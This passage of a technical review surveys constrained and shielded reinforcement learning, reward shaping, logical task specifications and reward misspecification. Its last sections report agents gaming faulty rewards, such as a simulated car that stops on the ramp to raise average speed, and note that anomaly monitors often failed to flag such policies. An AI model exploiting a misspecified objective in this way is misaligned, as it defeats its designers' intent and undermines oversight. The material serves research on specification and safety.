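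They also argue that a limit makes it easier to hold the designer to account. Raising a limit from 1% to 3% visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight looks like tuning a setting. They still recommend penalties for mere preferences, which have no clear threshold.

### Limits as a replacement for reward tuning

Roy and colleagues used limits to describe behaviour in general, with video games in mind. Each of their costs is 1 on steps where some condition holds and 0 otherwise, so its limit is the largest share of steps on which the condition may hold, such as "in lava on at most 1% of steps". The designer can choose this limit without first training an agent to find out what range of costs is normal.

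One experiment imposed five limits on an agent, which covered lava, the marker, energy, speed and time off the ground. When trained under any one of these limits, the agent could satisfy it and still reach the goal. Under all five together, it satisfied the limits but failed the task entirely, because it had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could not improve without breaking a limit along the way.

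The researchers fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. Its multiplier grew while the agent kept failing, which pushed the agent through policies that broke the other limits until it reached ones that satisfied all the constraints. Learning was fastest when this multiplier also raised the weight of the main reward, which included a small bonus for progress. The five-limit agents trained for 10 million steps, while the failed search over three penalties had used about a billion. The method also worked with four limits on a much larger map with buildings and mountains, after up to 50 million steps.

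A limit on expected cost is still a weak guarantee, because it constrains only the average. A limit of 0.02 collisions per run allows a policy that has ten collisions in one run out of 500 and none in the others. The agent also often breaks the limit during training because the multiplier takes time to rise, as *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out. These violations may not matter in a game, but they do on a physical robot.

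### Constraints taken from a formula

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, take the constraints from a temporal logic formula. A program converts the formula into an automaton and finds the states from which success is impossible, such as "failed" in the warehouse example. For every other state, it works out which condition must stay true to avoid those states. In "seeking A" and "seeking B", the condition is "not in O". The constraint can change during a run, as in "avoid O until you reach A".

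The agent learns two estimates for each action, the usual Q-value and the lowest safety score to expect from that point on. The safety score is a robustness score that is negative during a violation. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among those whose predicted lowest score is above 0.

Predicting the lowest score is easier than predicting a sum of future costs, because the agent only has to learn whether a violation lies ahead, not how many violations there will be. The designer can also use the same limit, 0, for every task. When the researchers used the usual sum of costs instead of the lowest score, with the best of four limits, the success rate on tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

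The experiments compared the method with two others on three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. One of the others learns a separate policy for each goal and applies a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. The other uses a reward machine with relabelled experience and shaping, and ends the run when a violation occurs. The table shows success rates averaged over the three robots, with five training runs per robot.

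| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Separate policies, penalty of 1,000 | Reward machine with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, then goal 2 | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Both goals, in either order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| One goal, always avoiding an area | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Avoid an area until goal 1, then goal 2 | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Loop between goals, always avoiding an area | 74% | 0% | 0% |

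The reward machine also failed on the first task, which has no constraint, so its low scores are weak evidence of how it handles safety. The method with the large penalty did well until the task included an area to avoid. Part of the new method's lead comes from hindsight experience replay. Without it, the method's average success rate on all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The researchers also trained a policy for a robot arm in a storage cabinet, with three goals and two obstacles. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on the real arm.

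Manganaris and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, learning converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, if one exists. They do not bound the number of violations before convergence. The constraint averages each run's lowest robustness score, so wide margins in most runs could hide failures in others.

### Building a shield

A shield prevents violations by blocking actions, both during training and afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews how to build one. Shields work for safety formulas, such as "always not in O", for which every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

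A robot is in a lane that ends at O. At each step it speeds up by one, holds its speed or brakes by one, and then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. Its top speed is 3.

1. **Model the risky part of the environment.** The model needs only the robot's speed and the number of free cells before O. It can leave out the box, the battery and the rest of the floor, which keeps it small.
2. **Mark the unsafe states.** A program combines the model with the automaton for the formula. Here, every state inside O is unsafe.
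3. **Find the dangerous states.** The program works backwards and marks each state from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding the states already marked. At speed 3 with one free cell, even braking moves the robot two cells, into O. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking leaves it at speed 2 with no free cells, which is dangerous too. The program stops when it finds no more such states.
4. **List the allowed actions.** In each remaining state, the shield allows every action that cannot lead to a marked state.

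At speed 2 with four free cells, speeding up would leave the robot at speed 3 with one free cell, so the shield blocks that action but allows the robot to hold its speed or brake. The shield does not use any information about the delivery. The learning algorithm decides which allowed action is best.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Many algorithms accept such a list. Replacement works with any algorithm, but the program must credit the reward to the replacement action, or the agent will associate the reward with the forbidden one. Könighofer and colleagues note that algorithms that converge in ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, as long as the shield doesn't change during training.

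### Allowing a little risk

The calculation above assumes that the brakes always work. If they can fail on any step and the shield must guard against the worst case, every forward movement is dangerous, since the brakes might keep failing until the robot reaches O. The shield would then allow the robot only to stand still.

A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the lowest achievable probability of a violation within some number of steps is at or below a threshold. Suppose the brakes fail on 1% of attempts, which leaves the speed unchanged. For the robot at speed 2 with four free cells, the probabilities are:

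| Action | Result if it works | Lowest probability of entering O |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | speed 3, one free cell | 100% |
| Hold | speed 2, two free cells | 1.01% |
| Brake | speed 1, three free cells | 0.01% |

With a threshold of 2%, the robot may hold or brake. With a threshold of 0.5%, it must brake.

Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a simulated delivery drone in a 5% wind, with risk thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The unshielded agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Agents with the other two shields stayed slightly further from the buildings than the unshielded agent, learned faster and earned more reward.

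Small risks can add up, however. In an example from the review, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The designer wants the total risk to be at most 10%. Before each step, the shield calculates that the agent could still take only safe actions afterwards, so it allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes the risky action on all four steps has a 34% chance of disaster.

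*RECREG* avoids this by giving each step its own share of the total allowed risk, here 2.5%. This keeps the total within the limit but rules out the risky action, even though taking it once would be acceptable. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that tracks how much of the allowed risk is left. Taking the risky action once uses up the whole 10%, and the shield then blocks it.

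### What the guarantee depends on

A shield with an absolute guarantee prevents the agent from ever violating the formula during training or use, however badly it has learned. Penalties and multipliers cannot guarantee this. Könighofer and colleagues tested agents against a second drone that actively tried to collide with them. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the drone and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but the shielded agent never collided and learned in a fraction of the time. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

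The shield's guarantee holds only within the model. If the brakes always work in the model but the real floor is wet, the shield can let the robot drive into O. A shield also can't correct a camera system that fails to recognize an obstacle. Shields can be hard to compute because realistic models may be very large, although the best methods handle billions of states.

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities could estimate them from samples, but the estimates may be wrong. If the brakes have worked 100 times out of 100, the best estimate of the failure rate is 0, yet a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the shield for the worst case within such intervals. With a failure rate of 3.6%, holding speed in the example above has a risk of about 3.7%, so a shield with a threshold of 2% blocks it. After 10,000 tries without a failure, the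 upper end of the interval is about 0.04%, and the shield allows holding speed.

The researchers tested both kinds of shield on two versions each of three small environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small or moderate samples, shields built on best estimates often fell short of the required safety, although the agents earned high rewards. The worst-case shields met the requirement whenever they could be built, but with few samples the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. As the samples increased, the rewards approached those earned with a shield built with full knowledge. The method needs a simulator, and the designer must know either which transitions are possible or how rare the rarest one can be.

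*RECREG* describes how the safety guarantee weakens as less is known about the environment. If the probabilities are known exactly, safety holds from the first step of training, as long as a safe policy exists from every starting state. If they are estimated during training, the guarantee is statistical. Without any model, the agent has to learn the risk of each action from experience, and the only guarantee is that these estimates eventually converge.

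### Learning within a permissive strategy

An older approach from logic first computes the set of allowed behaviours, then lets the agent learn within it. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, compute a permissive strategy, which lists allowed actions for each situation so that any choice among them satisfies a temporal logic formula. For a safety formula, one strategy can include every successful behaviour, so the agent loses nothing by staying within it.

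This generally fails for "eventually" formulas. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for every step it spends at its charger and must eventually make a delivery. It can always earn more by waiting one more step, but waiting forever violates the formula, so no policy with finite memory is best. The designer can resolve this conflict by adding a deadline, which turns "eventually" into a safety formula.

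Wen and colleagues measured how deadlines affect return and learning time. On a 3-by-3 grid, one robot had to avoid another and keep returning to either of two corners. It earned a reward of 1 whenever it stood diagonally opposite the other robot, and the highest possible return was 10. A general permissive strategy reached a return of 5.74 after 10 seconds of learning. A deadline of about 4 moves between corner visits raised this to 8.09 in the same time, and a deadline of about 20 moves raised it to 9.86 but took 276 seconds.

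### Constraints that stop the agent from learning

Some constraints are impossible to meet. If no action is safe, no shield exists, and the designer has to relax the requirement. With a multiplier, the problem is less obvious because the multiplier keeps growing. For 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, then replaced that rule with a feasible one. The multiplier grew so large that training collapsed. When they scaled the multipliers and the weight of the main reward to add up to 1, training stayed stable. Ramirez and colleagues suggest watching for a multiplier that never stops growing, as a sign that the constraint can't be satisfied.

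Other constraints can be met, but the agent is too cautious to learn how. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short path, where a guard sometimes appears, and a longer path with a fixed cost that is within the limit. When the guard was rare enough, a risk-averse agent took neither path and never reached the goal. According to the researchers, the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and did not explore it enough to correct the estimate. An agent that explored more optimistically learned the right route.

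Relaxing the limit does not reliably help. *SB-TRPO* (2025) examines tasks that should have no unsafe events, on which earlier methods spend much of their training recovering from violations instead of improving at the task. Raising the cost limit for those methods from 0 to 15 made agents much less safe on the easier tasks and earned them little more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened.

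## Tactics: telling the agent how to reach the goal

A designer can give an agent a tactic as a hint, which the agent may drop if it finds something better, or as a requirement, which it must follow even if something better exists. A shaping reward can serve as a hint, and a clause in the task formula is a requirement.

### Two doors

A robot must reach a goal on the far side of a wall with two doors. Its first step takes it to a door, and its second takes it either through to the goal or into a dead end that ends the run. It reaches the goal in 70% of runs when it uses the left door and 95% when it uses the right. The designer mistakenly believes that the left door is better.

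The designer can write the tactic into the formula, as "eventually (at the left door and eventually at the goal)". A run through the right door now counts as a failure even if it reaches the goal. The best possible policy goes left and succeeds 70% of the time.

The designer can instead give the left door a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Suppose the task reward is 1 at the goal and the discount factor is 0.9.

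| Door | Return from the task reward | Shaping reward on reaching the door | Shaping reward on leaving it, discounted | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.63 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.63 |
| Right | 0.855 | 0 | 0 | 0.855 |

The theorem on potentials guarantees that the right door remains the better choice, but the agent takes longer to learn this. Reaching the left door earns 0.9 at once, so an agent whose estimates start at 0 soon prefers it. If the agent chooses at random in one run out of ten, it tries the right door in one run out of twenty. Suppose each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. Ignoring chance, the right door's estimate then takes about 26 tries to pass 0.63, so the agent favours the wrong door for roughly the first 500 runs.

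A plain bonus for choosing the left door, with no later deduction, falls between the two. If the bonus is below 0.225, the right door still has the higher return. Above that, the agent learns to go left permanently. The designer cannot know this threshold without knowing the success rates.

### Subgoals as hints

Many tactics are a sequence of subgoals. In the warehouse, a designer might advise the robot to pass through the east aisle, then pick up the box at A, then deliver it to B. An automaton can track these subgoals, with a potential of 0 at the start, 0.3 after the robot passes through the aisle, 0.6 after it then reaches A, and 0 when the run ends.

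With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot earns 0.27 for passing the aisle and another 0.24 for reaching A. It later loses both amounts, as with any potential over automaton states. A robot that takes the west aisle earns no early credit, but it receives the full task reward on delivery.

The tactic here is a formula, but it is only a hint because it supplies a potential for reward shaping and does not help define success.

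### Advice about actions

Tactics often concern actions, such as "turn left here", and a potential over states can express that only indirectly. Potential-based advice, which Wiewiora and two co-authors introduced in 2003, gives a potential to each pair of state and action. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes two forms, one that looks ahead to the next action and one that looks back to the previous one. The look-ahead form pays

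F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes in s′. This lowers the learned value of each action by its own potential, so the agent must add the potential back when it chooses, as in Jiang and colleagues' method for endless tasks. Otherwise, a potential of 0.5 on choosing the right door would cut that door's value from 0.855 to 0.355, and good advice would send the agent left.

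Few people find it natural to express advice as a potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, set out what a better method would do: accept any reward function as advice, leave the best policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. Dynamic potential-based advice, published in 2015 by Harutyunyan and colleagues, seemed to do all three. The adviser supplies any reward, such as 1 for going left, and the agent learns a potential from it as though the reward were the advice with its sign reversed. Once the potential has settled, it satisfies

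Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is exactly the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaped values differ from the true ones only by the potential at the start of training. If that is 0, the agent has nothing to add back.

Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw in this argument. At each moment the difference is the current potential, which is no longer 0. In the two-door example, the potential of going left settles at −1, so the shaped value of the left door is 0.63 + 1 = 1.63, and the agent goes left forever. The advice now acts as a plain bonus. When they tested the method on a grid of four cells, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, the agent never learned the best route, even with more exploration.

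Adding back the current potential restores the guarantee but removes the benefit of the advice. On the same small grid, a corrected agent given good advice learned more slowly than an agent given none. This happens because the potential keeps changing while the agent learns. If the potential was −0.2 when the agent earned a bonus of 0.2 for following the advice, and has since fallen to −0.6, adding it back subtracts 0.6 from an estimate that rose by only 0.2, so the agent ends up avoiding what the adviser recommended.

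Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and, separately, a value for following the advice. To choose an action, it adds the two values, multiplying the advice value by a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0. Once the weight reaches 0, the agent acts on its Q-values alone. In the two-door example, advice worth 1 outweighs the right door's advantage until the weight drops below 0.225. If the weight takes 100 runs to reach 0, the advice stops misleading the agent after about 78 runs, provided the agent has learned both doors' values by then.

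PIES found the best route on the small grid with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in a cart-pole task. But the researchers tuned the speed of the fade to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best setting was 50 runs for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer who already knew whether the advice was good would not need the safeguard.

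### Replacing the goal with a tactic

A designer who trusts a tactic can reward it instead of the goal. *Tactical Reward Shaping* (Zhang and Rosendo, 2019) does this for a student contest in which two robots fight two others. All the robots have the same health and do the same damage, so two robots attacking one have an advantage. Zhang and Rosendo therefore chose one enemy as the target and rewarded each robot at every step for being close to it, with an extra reward when both attacked the same enemy. They gave no reward for winning.

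The researchers added another term to keep the robots away from the other enemy. As printed, it subtracts more the farther the robots are from that enemy, which would draw them towards it. The researchers report that the term led to a safer route, so the sign may be a misprint.

After two million training episodes, Zhang and Rosendo matched the learned policy against a version of A*, a standard shortest-path method, that had the same target and kept a safe distance from the other enemy. Each match ended when one team had two robots on one enemy. A* did this first in 89–94% of matches and the learned policy in 13–24%. Training took hours, while A* needed about 100 milliseconds. Zhang and Rosendo conclude that a well-chosen goal can remove the need for learning. But they did not measure how often either team would have won, so the experiment tests how well each method carries out the tactic,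 not whether the tactic is good.

The shaping methods compare as follows:

| Method | Does the best policy for the original task stay best? |
|---|---|
| Potential over states or subgoals | Yes |
| Potential-based advice, with the potential added back | Yes |
| Dynamic advice as first published | No |
| Dynamic advice with the correction | Yes, but good advice slowed learning |
| PIES | Yes, once the weight on the advice reaches 0 |
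| Rewarding the tactic instead of winning | No guarantee |

### Sequences and choices in a formula

A formula can also offer the agent a choice of tactics. SpectRL, a specification language for reinforcement learning, has four constructions:

- "achieve b": reach a state where b is true.
- "φ ensuring b": satisfy φ while b stays true throughout.
- "φ₁; φ₂": satisfy φ₁, then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂": satisfy at least one of the two.

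The warehouse task is "(achieve at A; achieve at B) ensuring not in O". For the two doors, a designer can write "(achieve left door or achieve right door); achieve goal". This formula describes both routes and leaves the agent to find out which is better. A third way round the wall would still count as a failure, so the agent can choose only among the routes the designer listed.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, present an algorithm called DiRL that exploits this structure. Its steps are:

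1. Convert the formula into a graph. Each node is a region the agent may have to reach, and each edge is a subtask, such as getting from the left door to the goal without entering a forbidden area.
2. Take the node that the agent can currently reach most reliably, beginning with the start. Train a separate neural network for each edge leading out of it.
3. Run each new policy many times to estimate its probability of success P, and give the edge a cost of −log P. Adding costs along a path then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest path is the most reliable one.
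4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the node with the cheapest path is a final one, and return the policies along that path. The agent follows each policy until it reaches the next region.

In each round, DiRL processes the unprocessed node with the lowest cost, as in Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. Suppose the robot always reaches the left door and then gets through in 70% of runs. It reaches the right door in 96% of runs and gets through from there in 99%. DiRL processes the left door first, because its cost is 0, and finds a path to the goal with a cost of 0.36. The right door has a cost of only 0.04, so DiRL processes it next and finds a path with a total cost of 0.05. This path now has the lowest cost and succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95%, so the poor tactic of using the left door only added some training time.

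If the robot could reach the right door in only 60% of runs, the cost of that door would be 0.51. DiRL would then choose the left route without training a policy beyond the right door, because no such policy could raise the right route's success rate above 60%.

Another reason DiRL waits to train each policy is that the policy's starting positions aren't known until the earlier policy has been trained. The policy from a door to the goal, for example, has to work from the positions in which the robot actually arrives at that door.

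The estimated product is a lower bound on the probability that the chosen policies satisfy the formula, but better policies may exist. DiRL trains each policy only to complete its own subtask, so a robot may enter a door at an angle that makes the next room harder. It also follows a single path, although the best path might differ between two positions in the same region. It must be able to restart the simulator from states it has already visited, but the researchers suggest that rerunning the earlier policies could provide those states.

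### Longer and longer tasks

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on a floor of 16 connected rooms with five increasingly long tasks. Each task was a chain of segments, and in each segment the agent had to reach one of two rooms and then a third while avoiding obstacles. They compared DiRL with a hierarchical planner and with methods based on reward machines, robustness scores and an earlier SpectRL algorithm. In results averaged over ten runs, none of these handled any task longer than the second. DiRL learned good policies for all five, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. It also succeeded when many of the doors were blocked.

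The results were similar for a simulated robot arm that had to move a block to a target. The formula required the arm to get near the block, hold it, lift it and then place it. DiRL learned this task, a version with a fixed target, and a version with a choice between two such sequences, while the other methods were ineffective. The order of subgoals is a tactic, but the formula makes it a requirement, so an arm that pushed the block along the table to the target would not satisfy the formula.

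The formula supplied the sequence of subtasks and the choices among them, while shaped rewards still helped each network learn its own short subtask. The competing methods date from 2021 or earlier, so the results show the value of splitting up a long task more than how DiRL would compare with current algorithms.

### Letting a program find the tactic

DiRL depends on a formula with useful subgoals. If the designer writes only "achieve goal", the graph has a single edge, and splitting up the task gains nothing. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes AutoSpec, which adds detail to a formula when learning fails. For each edge whose policy falls short of the user's required probability of success, AutoSpec samples runs and tries up to four kinds of change until one works.

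It first redraws regions, either by shrinking the target to the part that runs reached or by adding the area where runs failed to the forbidden zone. If that isn't enough, it adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs. Next, it separates the starting positions that led to success from those that did not, and keeps only the successful ones. Last, it looks for a detour through another region already in the graph. The table shows how often the agent succeeded before and after each change. The researchers designed each test around a single problem on a floor of nine rooms.

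| Problem | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Shrink the goal region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Forbid the passage | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting positions cannot lead to the goal | Keep only the good ones | 40% | 80% |

In a fifth test, the direct route was blocked and always failed, and AutoSpec found a way round.

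Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original, so the agent cannot succeed at the new task by doing something the designer ruled out. But the refined formula may also exclude good runs, because AutoSpec's tactics are requirements, like those a designer writes into a formula. Suppose the two-door robot starts with the formula "achieve goal", learns badly, and happens to succeed only by the left door. AutoSpec could then place a waypoint there. If the user asked for a success rate of 60%, the left door's 70% would be enough for AutoSpec to accept the change, and the new formula would rule out the better door.

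The gains also depend on the learning algorithm. On a floor of 100 rooms with two choices along the way, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. On randomly generated floors of the same size, it raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%, and the average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. With a different algorithm, which spread its training over all the edges at once, the agent never completed the later subtasks, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from and could not refine the formula.

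### One plan, or a response to each opponent

When the agent has opponents, a tactic that works against one may fail against another. Strategy logic extends temporal logic with the phrases "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", and their order matters. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a ship and a pirate on a 3-by-3 grid. The ship starts in the middle of the top row and must reach the middle of the bottom row. It cannot cross the centre, where the pirate starts, so it must go down the left or right side.

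| Pirate's plan | Ship goes left | Ship goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait on the left side | intercepted | safe |
| Wait on the right side | safe | intercepted |
| Stay in the centre | safe | safe |

"There is a strategy for the ship that succeeds against every strategy of the pirate" is false, because each column contains an interception. "For every strategy of the pirate, there is a strategy for the ship that succeeds" is true, because each row has a safe entry. The statements differ because in the second, the ship's strategy can depend on the pirate's.

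To use a response, the agent needs to know which opponent it faces. In the example, each vessel observes only its own position, so a ship choosing its route could not tell what the pirate plans to do. The second formula is true, but a ship could not reliably act on it using only its own observations.

SLICR tries to infer the opponent's strategy from what the agent has observed so far. A neural network compresses the agent's history into 32 numbers and is trained so that they predict what the opponents see and do, including their next five actions. The agent's policy takes these numbers as an extra input. The reward at each step is the robustness score of the run so far, measured against the temporal logic part of the formula. The researchers also train a filter that discards experience against opponents who act at random.

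Training replaces "every strategy" in the formula with a finite pool of opponents. In the two football tasks compared below, the pool had ten teams that defended in three styles. The researchers then tested the agent on the same teams and on new ones, some of which used a fourth style. Their proof that SLICR maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula assumes that the 32 numbers lose no information about the opponent and that higher robustness scores go with more frequent success, but neither assumption holds in general.

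### Football and StarCraft

In the football tasks, one attacker starts near midfield with the ball and must score against a goalkeeper and five defenders. In the StarCraft tasks, a small team of units must destroy an enemy team. The table compares a single plan for all opponents with a separate response to each. Both approaches use the same temporal logic formula and amount of training. Results are medians over ten runs, given as goals per 100 attempts for football and win rates for StarCraft.

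| Task | One plan, familiar opponents | One plan, new opponents | Responses, familiar opponents | Responses, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all defenders behind the attacker | 12 | 14 | 47 | 37 |
| Football, two defenders in front | 24 | 12 | 40 | 44 |
| StarCraft, three marines on each side | 96% | 87% | 99% | 89% |
| StarCraft, five mixed units on each side | 98% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
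| StarCraft, three stalkers against three zealots | 98% | 87% | 100% | 86% |

Responding to the opponent helped a lot in football but little in StarCraft, where one plan was nearly always enough. In football, the responding agent's network had almost twice as many parameters, so some of its advantage may come from the larger network.

SLICR also beat LIAM, an earlier method for modelling opponents, by up to 30 goals in 100 on the first football task. Against new opponents in the stalker task, SLICR won about 90% of battles with one training algorithm, while LIAM rarely won. But LIAM learned from each game's usual reward, so this comparison doesn't show how much of SLICR's advantage came from the formula and how much from its method of modelling opponents.

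To isolate the formula's effect, Rafieioskouei and colleagues also trained SLICR with an ordinary shaped reward instead of rewards from the formula. With two defenders in front, the formula led to up to 15 more goals per 100 attempts against familiar teams and up to 20 more against new ones. With all the defenders behind, it led to up to 10 more against familiar teams, but the shaped reward did better against new teams for most of the training. In the StarCraft stalker task, the formula raised the win rate by up to 30 percentage points against familiar opponents and up to 35 against new ones, although both versions eventually approached 100% against familiar opponents. In the other StarCraft tasks, it mostly helped early in training. The figures above are the widest gaps at any point in training, so the typical gaps were smaller.

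The formulas contain a good deal of guidance. The football formula lists ten checkpoints for the attacker to pass in order, then a shot on target, then a goal. The StarCraft formula includes the change in the two teams' total health from one step to the next, which is close to a shaped reward written in logical notation. The test therefore compares two hand-made sources of frequent feedback and doesn't show that a formula stating only the goal would do as well.

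### Timing, style and know-how

*Operationalizing Tactical Representations* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2021) describes tactics as a middle level between single actions and overall strategy. Its program plays the strategy game Freeciv, and one of its tactics is to pick an enemy unit, close in, attack it and start again. A formula can express this repeated sequence, but the tactic also involves choosing a target during play, waiting for a good moment and coping when a step fails. Hinrichs and Forbus write that combat tactics were especially hard because such tactics depend on timing, on events that trigger actions and on decisions made along the way. Generalizing them from recorded games would take far too many examples. They wrote the outline of each tactic by hand and had the program learn specific decisions, such as which unit to use.

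Timing is easy to specify when a clock or sensor defines the moment, as in "attack within 30 seconds of seeing the enemy". The instruction "attack when they are overstretched" needs a proposition for "overstretched", or a potential that is higher in those states. Either way, someone has to define those states, and an experienced player may recognize them without being able to define them.

Adding a style such as "defend by pressing high up the pitch" to a potential doesn't change the best policy, so a fully trained team presses only if pressing wins or makes no difference to winning. If the style is a requirement instead, a single moment of retreat could make the whole match a failure. Rafieioskouei and colleagues needed defenders with different styles for their opponent pool, and produced them with small plain rewards at each step rather than formulas. They gave these rewards, with a weight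 of 0.001, for things like staying near the penalty area or closing in on the ball. Such rewards can produce a style, but they don't guarantee any limit on how much defensive strength a team will give up for it.

Some know-how fits neither form because the person who has it cannot put it into words. Most cyclists can demonstrate the steering corrections that keep them upright but could not write them down. Bahrpeyma treats demonstrations, together with advice, as one source of shaping rewards. A designer could, for example, give higher potentials to states that resemble those in an expert's recorded runs, and the agent could still abandon the expert's method for a better one. The recording contains the expert's choices but not the reasons for them. If the expert used the left door because the right one was locked that day, the shaping reward will still encourage the agent to use the left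 door after the right one is unlocked.

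## Errors in the reward or the formula

An agent can learn exactly what its designer wrote and still do the wrong thing if the reward or formula doesn't express what the designer meant. Two examples are the bicycle that circled its starting point and the policy that failed half the time despite a high average robustness score. Better training doesn't fix such an error and often makes its effects worse.

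### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they wrote a true reward, representing what the designer wants, and one or more faulty versions, making nine faulty rewards in all. They trained agents on the faulty rewards, using neural networks that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents on both the true and the faulty rewards.

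In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to merge onto a highway. The true reward included the average commute time, but the faulty reward used average speed instead. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway. If the self-driving car merges, all 21 slow to 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the others keep going at 30, and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the faulty reward, although the car on the ramp never arrives. Small networks learned to merge, and larger ones learned to stop.

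The table groups the nine rewards by type of error and counts how many led larger networks to a lower true reward.

| Error | Traffic example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right quantities | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in too small an area | speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

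In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. In Riverraid, one faulty reward did no harm as networks grew, but the true reward fell with longer training.

Checking whether the two rewards usually agreed would not have revealed most of these errors either. In all but one of the environments and rewards the researchers checked, runs with a higher faulty reward also tended to have a higher true reward. They also tested three programs that flagged a policy as suspicious if its actions differed too much from those of a trusted policy. Each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

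Some of these results depend on what the researchers counted as the true reward. The insulin agent minimized the patient's health risk, and the larger networks did this better. Pan and colleagues counted this result as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, and the larger networks used more insulin.

### How experts write rewards

Pan and colleagues put the errors in deliberately, whereas Booth and colleagues studied how people make them. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water grid world described earlier, in which the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty.

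In a world of at most 36 cells, the correct policy was optimal under 25 of the 30 participants' rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but it was still optimal under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore failed to describe the task.

One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns about 0.3 per step. The food can be nine steps away, and the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, so 61% of trips that long fail. A successful trip gives 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating and −1 on each of the nine steps back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

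This participant, like 83% of the group, had ranked the states from best to worst and chosen reward values to match. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. Participants also added rewards to guide learning in 97% of cases, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them.

Booth and colleagues found that participants also fitted their rewards to a particular algorithm. They retrained agents with standard versions of three algorithms, using every reward each participant had tried. For 15 of 22 participants, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, the ranking of rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8. With one reward, the agent spent 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training at 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000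 at 0.8.

Similar habits have been found outside the laboratory. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers asked the teams behind published driving agents how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error, and only one of ten publications gave the complete reward setup. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces some errors to users' wrong beliefs about the agent and to the difficulty of predicting what a reward will lead it to do.

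### Checking a reward before training

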